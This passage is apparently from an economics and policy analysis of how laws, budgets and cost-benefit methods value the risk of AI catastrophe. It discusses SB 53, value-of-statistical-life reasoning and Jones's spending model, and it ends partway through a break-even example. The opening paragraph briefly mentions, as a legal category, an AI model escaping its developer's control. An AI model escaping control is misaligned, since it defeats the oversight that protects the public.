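AI laws look insensitive to scope on their face. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk by a minimum level of harm. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind the law lists, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

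New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

California's law puts every risk above the floor in the same category. At the benchmark of $10 million per statistical life, removing a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 51 people is worth about $500,000. Removing the same chance of an event that kills every American is worth $3.4 trillion, nearly seven million times as much. In both cases, a large developer's basic duty is to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. Fines depend on how severe the violation is, but the maximum of $1 million per violation leaves little room to distinguish between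 risks that differ this much in size.

The law does take some account of scale. The deadline for reporting an incident shortens from 15 days to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A company's plan may also set several tiers of risk with different precautions, but the company chooses the tiers and doesn't have to set any.

There are good reasons to write a law this way. A floor is simple to apply, and it doesn't require agreement on the probability of extinction, on which experts differ by a factor of 40 or more. A company could spend years in court disputing a duty that depended on that probability. The same precautions may also protect against disasters of very different sizes, because a developer that can't keep control of a model probably can't limit how many people it harms.

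A minimum harm threshold also needn't reflect how legislators value lives. It determines which companies must make a plan, and they can still put the worst dangers first in that plan. But a company has no legal reason to do more about extinction than about the smallest disaster that meets the threshold, and preventing extinction may cost more.

Legislators could add tiers based on how many people a model could help to kill. For example, the law could require basic precautions at 50 deaths, stricter ones at 10,000, and outside approval at a million. Regulators would still have to judge what a model could do, which is hard, but they would not have to estimate how likely those deaths were.

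The federal proposals of late 2026 go further than the state laws in other ways. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

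Blocking or approving a model is a yes-or-no decision. A regulator could demand stronger evidence of safety for a model that might kill millions than for one that might kill dozens, but nothing in Transformer's description ties a company's duties to the expected number of deaths. How the regulator treated larger risks would depend largely on whether its staff are more sensitive to scope than the officials in the experiments were.

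The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to scaling with harm, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Damages normally rise with the number of victims, so a company would have a reason to worry more about larger accidents. That incentive stops growing once the damages exceed what the company owns, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. A developer that would go bankrupt after killing ten thousand people has no further financial reason to avoid killing ten million.

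### What a small budget shows

Budgets also give some evidence of how policymakers respond to risk. For fiscal year 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up a US AI Safety Institute, which the government later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the safety of nuclear power plants, had about $940 million. Britain started with more, giving £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute.

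Even if AI is the greater danger, the gap of more than 90 times between the two American bodies' budgets partly reflects their different jobs. The nuclear regulator licenses and inspects dozens of working reactors, and it recovers most of its budget from industry fees. The AI institute began as a small research and testing office with no licensing power. Congress could also impose large safety costs on AI companies without adding much to any agency's budget, so public spending is a poor measure of a country's effort.

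How much to spend on a danger depends on how much risk the next dollar would remove, not just on the size of the danger. A government that believed AI was extremely dangerous might still spend little if it had few good projects to fund or could not hire enough people who understood the technology. A government that thought the risk was tiny would also spend little, even if it responded correctly to scope.

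Following one government over time would be more informative. Suppose its own estimate of the risk rose tenfold, the projects it could fund were as good as before, and it still spent the same amount. Scope insensitivity would explain that better than budget limits or disagreement with outside experts would.

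## How much is reducing AI catastrophe risk worth in cost-benefit analysis?

A government could be right to keep its spending on AI risk unchanged after its estimate of the risk rose tenfold, even though this would look like scope insensitivity. In the best-known economic model of the question, by Jones, the right amount to spend is zero whether the risk of extinction is 0.02% or 0.2%. Because the person in the model has perfectly consistent preferences, the model gives an idea of what a correct response to a growing risk looks like, which the benchmark can't do because it only multiplies.

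### The choice in the model

Jones imagines an average person deciding how much income to give up for AI safety. For a first period of about ten years, the person has income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If that doesn't happen, the person lives out the rest of their life, which is worth βV today. V is the wellbeing those later years will bring, and β shrinks it a little because it comes later. The person picks x to make this as large as possible:

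u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV,

where u is the wellbeing they get from consumption. At the best choice,

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

The left side is the wellbeing lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. If the right side is larger, the person should spend more.

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives a more useful version:

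x ÷ c = η × δ × [βV ÷ (u′(c) × c)].

The optimal ratio of spending to consumption is the product of three factors: effectiveness (η), which is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more; the risk itself; and the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. A VSL of $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, both of which Jones considers cautious, optimal spending is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8% of consumption.

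Under this formula, spending is proportional to risk only if effectiveness stays fixed, but both effectiveness and the remaining risk change with the amount spent.

### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones compares AI risk to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity while trying to avoid it. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. In an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, Jones estimated that society would give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44% of people.

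The comparison shows that a rich country can make a sacrifice of this size, but as Jones acknowledges, it is a weaker guide to the right amount. About 1.3 million Americans died despite the 4% loss of output, so the benefit of that loss was the deaths it prevented, which nobody can count. People were also reacting to a disease that was already filling hospitals, which is when they tend to take small probabilities seriously.

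In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argues that everyone knew what Covid deaths were and what avoiding them cost, while both are vague for AI. He suggests another comparison with climate change, on which the United States spends 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

### From 1.8% to 15.8% of GDP

To get a firmer number, Jones has to say how well safety spending works. He assumes that

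δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)],

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α sets how quickly money removes it. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which takes the risk from 1% to 0.75%. These are guesses, and deliberately gloomy ones about what money can do.

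On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
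| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 | 0.56% |

In the fifth row, the best amount to spend oddly falls even though safety work becomes more effective, because it takes less money to do most of what can be done.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations that drew the assumptions at random, with a starting risk between zero and 2%. Spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he let the starting risk go as high as 10%, average spending rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 13%.

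Zero is the best amount when even the first dollar isn't worth spending. As an approximation, this happens when

(share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes) × (years of spending) × (willingness to pay to remove that risk, in years of GDP) < 1.

In the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above one. If the starting risk is 0.1%, the product falls to 0.3, and the best spending is zero. The best spending is also zero if the remedy is five times weaker.

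Jones's slides from August 2025 repeat these simulation results, and the published chapter still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. In January 2026 he told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that this meant more than $310 billion a year and that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

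The best amount to spend on reducing a risk can never exceed the most a person would pay for the reduction, since nobody should spend $100 on something worth $60 to them. The baseline fails this check because it puts the best amount to spend above the most a person would pay.

Spending 15.8% of a GDP per person of $85,000 costs about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over ten years. That lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at a VSL of $10 million, so the spending costs far more than the benefit is worth. The rough calculation at the start of Jones's own paper doesn't have this problem. In that calculation, removing the whole 1% risk is worth $100,000, or about 5% of GDP a year over two decades.

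The cause seems to be a mix-up of units. The model's first period is ten years long, and the risk formula includes ten years of spending. But the value of life is measured in years of consumption, about 120 after allowing for the decade's delay, and the model compares it with consumption in the first period as if that period lasted one year. The model therefore includes the benefit of ten years of safety work but only one year of the consumption given up for it. Measured in ten-year periods, the rest of a life is worth about 12 periods of consumption.

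This is easy to correct because the best amount to spend depends only on the product of the risk and the value of life. If the value of life is a tenth as large, the risk must be ten times as large to justify the same spending. The 8.3%, 15.8% and 23.2% in the table then apply to starting risks of 5%, 10% and 20%, and at 1% the best amount is zero. Spending would also be zero in most of the main simulations, where the risk never goes above 2%.

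The correction changes the headline result a lot, but it doesn't overturn the case for spending. The surveyed AI researchers' median estimates were 5% or 10%, and at those risks the corrected model still implies spending 8% to 16% of GDP a year. Under the baseline assumptions, though, a 1% risk is no longer enough to justify spending.

Those assumptions are also very pessimistic about cheap, early safety work. It is hard to believe that spending a whole year of American output would remove only a quarter of the risk, and the first few billion dollars could do far more per dollar than the average. We can avoid assuming how risk falls with spending by asking how much risk a given budget must remove to be worth its cost. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $9,000 a person, which is worth it if it lowers the risk by at least 0.09 percentage points.

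The hardest thing to know is how much safety research would reduce the risk, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also treats as the main unknown. The paper adds a complication missing from Jones's model. Safety research uses the same computing power that advances the frontier, so slower AI progress is part of the cost of safety.

### Why a VSL can't be multiplied up forever

By the benchmark, removing a 50% risk of death is worth $5 million, but few people could pay that much, however they perceived the risk. Each payment also leaves a person with less money and makes each remaining dollar more valuable to them, so they will pay less for each further cut in risk.

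A utility function, which is what economists call the formula for u, keeps track of this. Jones uses one in which the value of an extra dollar falls to a quarter when consumption doubles. Suppose people pay a share s of their income every year for ten years to remove a risk p completely, and the rest of their lives is worth 120 years of consumption. The most they would pay is the s that solves

1 ÷ (1 − s) = 1 + 12p.

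For small risks this gives s = 12p, the same as multiplying by the VSL. For large risks s approaches 100% without reaching it. The table compares the two methods, and the last column gives the best spending level in the corrected version of Jones's model. All amounts are shares of yearly income, for ten years.

| Risk | VSL multiplied up | Most people would pay to remove all of it | Best amount to spend |
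|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0 |
| 1% | 12% | 11% | 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 38% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 120% | 55% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 240% | 71% | 23.2% |

The third column is the one to compare with surveys. The scope elasticity is about 0.95 between a risk of 0.1% and one of 1%, but 0.37 between 10% and 20%. Someone who would pay only 1.3 times as much to remove a 20% risk as to remove a 10% risk is therefore behaving quite consistently.

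This is a partial defense for people with high estimates of AI risk, but it doesn't justify the survey results on road deaths and private safety. The risks in those surveys were around 1 in 10,000, where the same formula gives an elasticity of almost exactly one, but the surveys often found 0.2 to 0.3.

Multiplying by the VSL is still fine for most single safety rules, even if the total risk is high, because each rule reduces the risk only slightly. But it gives the wrong value for eliminating AI risk entirely.

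The last column can't serve as a scope test, because the same preferences produce very different elasticities depending on which risks are compared. Spending is zero up to a risk of about 2.4%, climbs almost in proportion to risk between 5% and 10%, then slows. Comparing a government's budgets at risks of 0.2% and 2% would give an elasticity of zero, while comparing them at 2% and 5% would give an infinite one.

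### When the risk might be worth taking

So far AI has arrived whatever anyone does, and the only choice has been how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked the earlier question of whether to use a dangerous AI in the first place. Suppose it raises economic growth to 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of extinction for every year of use. People should carry on as long as

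value of a year of life (in years of consumption) < growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption at the time of the estimate. Growth from AI divided by its catastrophe risk is 10, which is more than six, so people should start using AI. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should stop once that ratio passes 10. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, meaning how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more.

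| Yearly risk | Risk aversion | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | none | 0 |

With a risk aversion of 1 (log utility), the person accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in return for being 55 times richer. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the same person goes from using the AI for forty years to never switching it on, because 10 ÷ 2 is 5 and life is already worth 6. The decision is therefore very sensitive to the size of the risk, the opposite of scope insensitivity.

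Most of the estimates in the literature put risk aversion above 1, which favours the cautious rows. In that case, consumption alone can improve life only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk of catastrophe. Jones illustrates this in his slides with a fourth flat-screen TV, which nobody needs. Medical gains are an exception because extra years of life don't lose their appeal as extra televisions do. If AI halved death rates, even a person with a risk aversion of 3 would accept a risk of about 25%. On this reasoning, only the total risk of death matters, whether it comes from cancer or AI.

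That last step is the most questionable one. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives an evolutionary argument that it isn't. A population can replace people who die separately, but not people who all die together, so it makes sense to fear a shared risk more than an equal private one. Members of the public who think of the future when reminded of it would probably agree.

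Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* calculates how much risk an ideal planner would accept. In its main case, AI raises growth to 30% a year, the planner discounts future wellbeing by 3% a year, and risk aversion is 1.5. The planner should then build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%.

This looks like strong support for caution, but it depends on a choice that has little to do with AI. Jones adjusts his formula so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption whatever the risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner set the value of life by saying that living is no better than being dead at some minimum level of consumption. Their results fit a present-day consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum, which works out as follows:

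| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of extinction | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | about 430 |
| 2 | 0.001% | about 47,000 |

People who accept ordinary pay for their work don't value a year of life at 430 years of consumption. The planner in the second row is cautious mostly because it places an implausibly high value on life. The first row is closer to the value that people's choices reveal, and it is the case for which Growiec and Prettner calculate willingness to pay.

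In that case, the planner would give up a share 1 − e^(−20.8p) of consumption every year, forever, to remove a risk p of immediate extinction. The share is 19% for a 1% risk and 87.5% for a 10% risk. About half of the 20.8 comes from the assumption that safe AI would bring 30% growth without end. With growth at its historical 1.75%, removing a 10% risk would be worth about 68% of consumption. These shares are large, but they rise less than in proportion to the risk. Increasing the risk from 1% to 10% raises the share less than fivefold.

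Growiec and Prettner add that the company heads and political leaders who decide whether to deploy such systems may be far less risk-averse than everyone else. Jones raises the same possibility about entrepreneurs. If so, the top row of each table might apply to the people making the decision, and the other rows to the people who live with the consequences.

### Counting the zeros

In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (September 2026), the economist Justin Wolfers makes a version of this argument for the public. He responds to the worry that slowing AI down would ruin the investments on which much of the US economy now depends by saying that Americans should get more comfortable with losing them. He argues that the investment equals a year or two of GDP growth, while the possible gains and losses from very powerful AI are in the quadrillions or quintillions of dollars, so the trillions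 that investors might lose have "too few zeros" to matter.

Wolfers's totals are about the right order of magnitude. With a VSL of $10 million, the lives of all Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion and those of everyone on Earth about $80 quadrillion. Reaching quintillions requires counting future generations or assuming an extraordinary boom. But nobody could pay these sums, and they measure the value of preventing certain death, not of lowering a risk. A fairer version of the argument is that guardrails costing $1 trillion are worth it for Americans if they cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.03 percentage points. That is a small reduction if the risk is several per cent, but the guardrails would still have to achieve it, and Wolfers's comparison of totals leaves out that condition.

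If a share price falls because a company has to be careful, the cost to count is the products the country gets later or never, rather than investors' losses. Those products could bring the longer lives and the end of drudgery that Wolfers lists among AI's benefits. Lashkari raises this point against Jones, since most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how fast it develops, so safety spending and the pace of AI may not be separate choices. A full calculation would count the delayed benefits as a cost, and the result would depend on how much one believes in them.

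It would also allow for learning. Lashkari points out that evidence about the danger arrives while people are adopting the technology, and he cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that slower adoption can be best when the harm is irreversible. Waiting is worth more if we learn something in the meantime. Models with a single choice at the start leave this out. They also leave out catastrophes that kill nobody, such as a permanent concentration of power, to which a VSL doesn't apply.

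### The case that leaves out future generations

Shulman and Thornley propose much less spending than Jones does, which makes their argument more robust. They list measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that the US government could fund for ten years for under $400 billion. Their low estimate of the benefit is $646 billion, or about $2,000 per American. Multiplying by the value of a statistical life (VSL) works at that size, since most people could pay $2,000 and hardly notice a change in the value of their next dollar.

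The case is stronger with less cautious inputs. Shulman and Thornley think the measures are more likely to lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points than by 0.1, which would make the benefits over five times the costs. Also using a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3% instead of 7% would make the benefits more than twenty times the costs. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share of the benefits, $517 billion, would cover the costs by itself.

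The weak link is the 0.1 points, which is a judgement, as they admit.

AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised spending. About $300 billion would go to pandemics, including $122 billion for a network that would monitor waterways and sewage for new germs. The calculation therefore shows that the package is worth buying, but provides little evidence about the AI part on its own. With the same cautious inputs, $10 billion would be justified if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

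Unlike reducing AI risk, preventing pandemics can also be justified by the historical record. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley can make this estimate because something like Covid has happened about once a century.

Counting future generations changes these results less than one might expect. In Jones's model, caring about one future generation the size of today's population triples the value of survival but raises the best spending only from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, because spending more leaves less income for everything else. Shulman and Thornley say that placing vast weight on the future could justify measures such as underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and large salaries to keep researchers from working on risky technologies.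 They think a government following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

They do leave room for people who care about the distant future. They argue that governments should fund things like refuges, which do little for anyone now alive, up to the amount that people today are willing to pay for them. Funding would then depend on willingness to pay, which the bird surveys measured so badly.

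### Several catastrophes at once

All of these calculations value one danger, or one package, as if nothing else competed for the money. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this can give badly wrong answers. Suppose a country faces four separate catastrophes. It would give up 20% of its consumption forever to eliminate any one of them, and eliminating each costs 15%. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but doing all four could still be a mistake.

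In this model, the benefits of averting catastrophes add up, while the costs multiply, because each new cost takes a share of an income already reduced by the others. With a risk aversion of 2, averting one catastrophe adds 1 ÷ (1 − 0.20) − 1 = 0.25 to the benefit, and paying for it multiplies the cost by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.15) ≈ 1.18. The country should avert the number of catastrophes that gives the highest ratio of benefit to cost.

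| Catastrophes averted | Benefit | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.63 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.92 | 1.04 |

Society should avert two of the four catastrophes and live with the others, even though all four are equally bad and each would be worth averting on its own. It would pay at most 50% of consumption to avert all four, less than the 80% it would pay in total if each were valued separately. A survey that asked four groups about one catastrophe each, and a fifth group about all four, would therefore find that the first four groups' amounts add up to far more than the fifth group's. This would not be a troublesome embedding effect, because each of the first four groups could reasonably leave out the money spent on averting the other catastrophes.

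The catastrophes in that paper destroy income. In a second paper (2020), Martin and Pindyck extended the argument to deaths by using the VSL to convert them into an equivalent loss of consumption.

The effect fades when the costs are small. If averting each catastrophe were worth 2% of consumption and cost 1.5%, the country should avert all four. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 0.13% of GDP over its ten years, so an agency could approve it without considering what other agencies were doing. A programme on the scale of Jones's results, at 8% to 16% of GDP, would compete for funding with pandemic defence, nuclear security and protection against other catastrophes.

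## Which values should AI regulators use?

A single AI safety rule would cost far less than the 8% to 16% of GDP in Jones's results, so an agency can treat it as an ordinary regulation. The agency still has to choose a value for the benefit. Suppose people would pay $100 for a small cut in the risk of catastrophe and $180 for a cut ten times as large. The agency could use those amounts, correct them or ignore them.

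### What US agencies have to do

The main guidance is Circular A-4, in which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules. OMB issued it in 2003 and replaced it in November 2023. The Trump administration withdrew the new version in January 2025, so the 2003 text applies again. In April 2025, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) likewise restored the 1992 version of the companion guidance on federal spending programmes.

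The two versions of Circular A-4 would treat an AI rule quite differently:

| | 2003 version, in force | 2023 version, withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly discount on future benefits | 3% and 7% | 2% |
| People outside the United States | Reported separately | Could count in the main total |
| Who gains and who loses | Described | Could give extra weight to people on low incomes |

Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, wanted an update but disliked the income weights because they combine efficiency and fairness in one figure (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026).

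Neither version has a separate method for catastrophes. When an agency can't put a number on an important benefit, the 2003 circular directs it to work out how large the benefit would have to be for the rule to break even. Many agencies do less than that. *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson 2025) notes that the analyses of many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates, and that some give no numbers for benefits.

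There is no single federal value of a statistical life (VSL), because agencies choose their own figures. In 2003 OMB observed that most estimates ran from about $1 million to $10 million. DOT uses $14.2 million. Each agency generally applies the same figure to everybody, and in February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission dropped a doubled VSL for children (Federal Register, 2026).

Political decisions have changed regulatory review more than the circular has. Epstein Becker & Green's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation* describes an executive order under which agencies must repeal ten rules for each new one. In October 2025, OIRA, the White House office that reviews rules, told its staff to review deregulatory actions within 28 days instead of 90. It also listed benefits of deregulation that agencies don't have to quantify, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom".

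Stuart Shapiro, a former analyst at that office, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) that the memo leaves a president who favours regulation with no reason to demand detailed analysis. A future president could also cite the memo as a precedent for counting a lower chance of extinction as a benefit without putting a number on it, as the memo allows for freedom.

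### Europe and Britain

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It described the benefits mostly in words. Legislators added the rules most relevant to AI catastrophe later, so the assessment didn't weigh their cost against a lower chance of disaster. Those rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which the law presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

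Britain's 2023 white paper left AI regulation to existing regulators, and the government's impact assessment compared this with other options, including a central AI regulator.

British safety regulation already has a rule for large accidents, though. Under 2001 guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, the risk of an industrial site killing 50 or more people in one event is intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Below that limit, operators must still reduce the risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which amounts to a cost-benefit test weighted toward safety.

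### Let the people who pay decide

The strongest argument for using WTP is in Sunstein's *The value of a statistical life* (2013). Suppose everyone would pay up to $60 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of cancer from arsenic in their drinking water, and removing it adds $100 to every water bill. Requiring the removal leaves each customer $40 worse off by their own valuation. They might have preferred to spend the money on food, or on avoiding a bigger risk. This is true even if they would pay more if they were richer, because the rule doesn't make them richer.

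In what Sunstein calls Easy Cases, the people who benefit from a rule also pay its whole cost. An AI safety rule isn't an Easy Case because everyone would share the protection, but developers and their investors would pay first, then customers through higher prices. Patients might also be harmed if the rule delayed a useful drug.

Whether a safety rule helps poor people depends partly on who pays for it. *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Sunstein 2023) gives an example in which poor people would pay $10 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk, but the government values the reduction at $100, the population average. If a car safety rule makes them pay the $100, they are worse off. If richer people bear most of the cost, as they might with a tax on the largest AI companies, poor people can gain from a rule even though they wouldn't have paid $100 for it themselves.

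But Sunstein defends WTP only when people are informed and free of serious bias. Someone who offers almost the same amount for a risk reduction ten times as large probably doesn't meet that condition, and survey evidence suggests many people do this. An agency that used their answers unchanged would adopt too many weak rules and too few strong ones.

Defenders of stated preferences can reply that regulators have biases too. Cordes makes this point about behavioural economics in general. In one experiment, federal officials were only slightly more sensitive to impact than the public. People also have a right to value things in ways that economists find odd. An agency that overrules the public whenever it dislikes an answer isn't measuring what the public wants.

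### Correct the answers with a constant VSL

An agency can instead take the VSL from choices about small, familiar risks and multiply it by the number of deaths a rule is expected to prevent. This respects what people will pay for safety in settings they understand and applies the same values consistently to settings they don't.

Suppose that people's survey answers match a $10 million VSL for a cut of 1 in 100,000 in the chance that everyone dies, and that scope elasticity is 0.25. The two methods then disagree on either side of that point:

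| Cut in the chance that everyone dies | Cost per person | Value from the survey | Value from the VSL | Who would approve the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $30 | $56 | $10 | Survey only |
| 1 in 100,000 | $80 | $100 | $100 | Both |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500 | $178 | $1,000 | VSL only |

The correction would therefore stop the first rule, which costs three times what the reduction in risk is worth.

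Sunstein adds that officials can't avoid putting a value on lives, because they do so whenever they pick one level of strictness over another. They can only decide which value to use.

Nobody knows which VSL is right. Estimates from nine of the early wage studies that US agencies relied on range from $0.7 million to $16.3 million. Any figure an agency picks reflects the extra pay people accept for small risks to their own lives at work, and they may value reducing a shared risk of human extinction more or less highly.

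In the last row of the table, the agency makes people pay $500 for something they say is worth $178. Anyone who takes survey answers at face value will object to this, and the only reply is that people would change their minds if they understood the numbers. Experiments with dots and calculators support that reply for some people, and mostly over ranges much smaller than the table's hundredfold range.

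### Leave surveys out altogether

Jerry Hausman and Peter Diamond intensified the dispute over contingent valuation with a 1994 article. In 2012, Hausman called the method hopeless. He argued that many respondents make up their answers on the spot and that survey values should carry no weight in public decisions.

He pointed to hypothetical answers that overstate what people would really pay, the embedding problem, and the gap between what people will pay for something and what they demand to give it up. In Sunstein's example of this gap, people would pay $25 to remove an existing risk of 1 in 100,000 but demand $100 to accept a new risk of the same size, so their VSL is $2.5 million or $10 million, depending on the question. This is a problem for AI because one regulator could describe advanced AI as a new risk that companies impose on the public, while another could describe safety rules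 as a benefit the public buys.

Hausman's criticism of surveys doesn't rule out wage-based VSLs, so people who reject surveys can still multiply a VSL by expected deaths. Sunstein notes that the gap between what people will pay to reduce a risk and what they will accept to bear it seems to disappear in wage data. But Hausman also has reason to be cautious about wage studies, because critics have shown how much their results depend on the model.

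Regulators can't infer from wages whether people value the survival of humanity beyond the lives lost. If agencies ignore surveys and have no other evidence, they will in effect set that additional value at zero. Hausman would leave such judgements to experts, but experts can have the same problem he found in the public. About half of the surveys that Burrows and colleagues reviewed passed a scope test, which is a poor record but better than a method that yields only noise would achieve.

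Survey researchers also reply that voters decide on bond issues and ballot measures after thinking about them for five minutes, and we still count their votes. This is a good argument for letting people choose, but a weaker one for treating their survey answers as prices.

### Refuse to name a probability

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of AI's existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics. There is no such record or accepted theory for human extinction caused by AI, so a percentage estimate of that risk is a personal judgement.

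In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median generalist with a strong forecasting record put it at 0.38%. The groups were still roughly that far apart after months of debate.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that frontier AI poses a more basic problem, because even the list of things that could go wrong is incomplete. Doctors don't know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and what it costs. The paper also warns of the Lucretius problem, the habit of expecting nothing worse than what has already happened.

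People who doubt estimates of AI catastrophe risk draw different conclusions about regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, and they distrust costly restrictions based on a guessed probability. Others infer that regulators should take precautions because nobody can rule out a disaster. Safety thresholds and liability also appeal to people with these doubts.

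Each of these approaches still depends on someone estimating the risk. Slowing AI could delay treatments that would save lives, so precaution alone can't settle whether to slow it unless someone judges which danger is larger. Regulators can apply the British limit of 1 in 5,000 a year only if an analyst can estimate how often a disaster will happen. Europe's limit of 10^25 operations is easy to check, but somebody had to guess how dangerous a model of that size might be.

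Liability lets courts and insurers price AI risk, but only for losses that someone can pay. EconoFact reports that OpenAI couldn't buy as much cover in 2025 as it might need for lawsuits, and that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents. Anthropic warns in the filing for its stock market listing that insurers may not have the capacity to cover large-scale harm (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government measures to build a proper insurance market. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that cover worth billions of dollars is possible by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. Even that much cover would pay for only a small part of the losses from a disaster on the scale of a pandemic.

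A regulator who lets a company release a model is treating the risk as small enough, even if no one wrote down a figure. This is the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, and Sunstein makes the same argument about the value of lives. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a probability is still a guess even when regulators can't avoid making one, and that an agency that writes down 3% will soon treat it as a measurement. Both points seem right, which suggests that agencies should calculate with probabilities but show as openly as possible how their conclusions depend on them.

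### What a $20 billion rule must achieve

Break-even analysis starts from a rule's cost and calculates how large the benefit must be to justify it. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) describes it, using an example adapted from Sunstein, as a way for analysts to help officials when nobody can put a dollar value on an important benefit. The Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism, where the chance of an attack is also unknown.

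Suppose an AI safety rule would cost the United States $20 billion a year, or about $59 a person.

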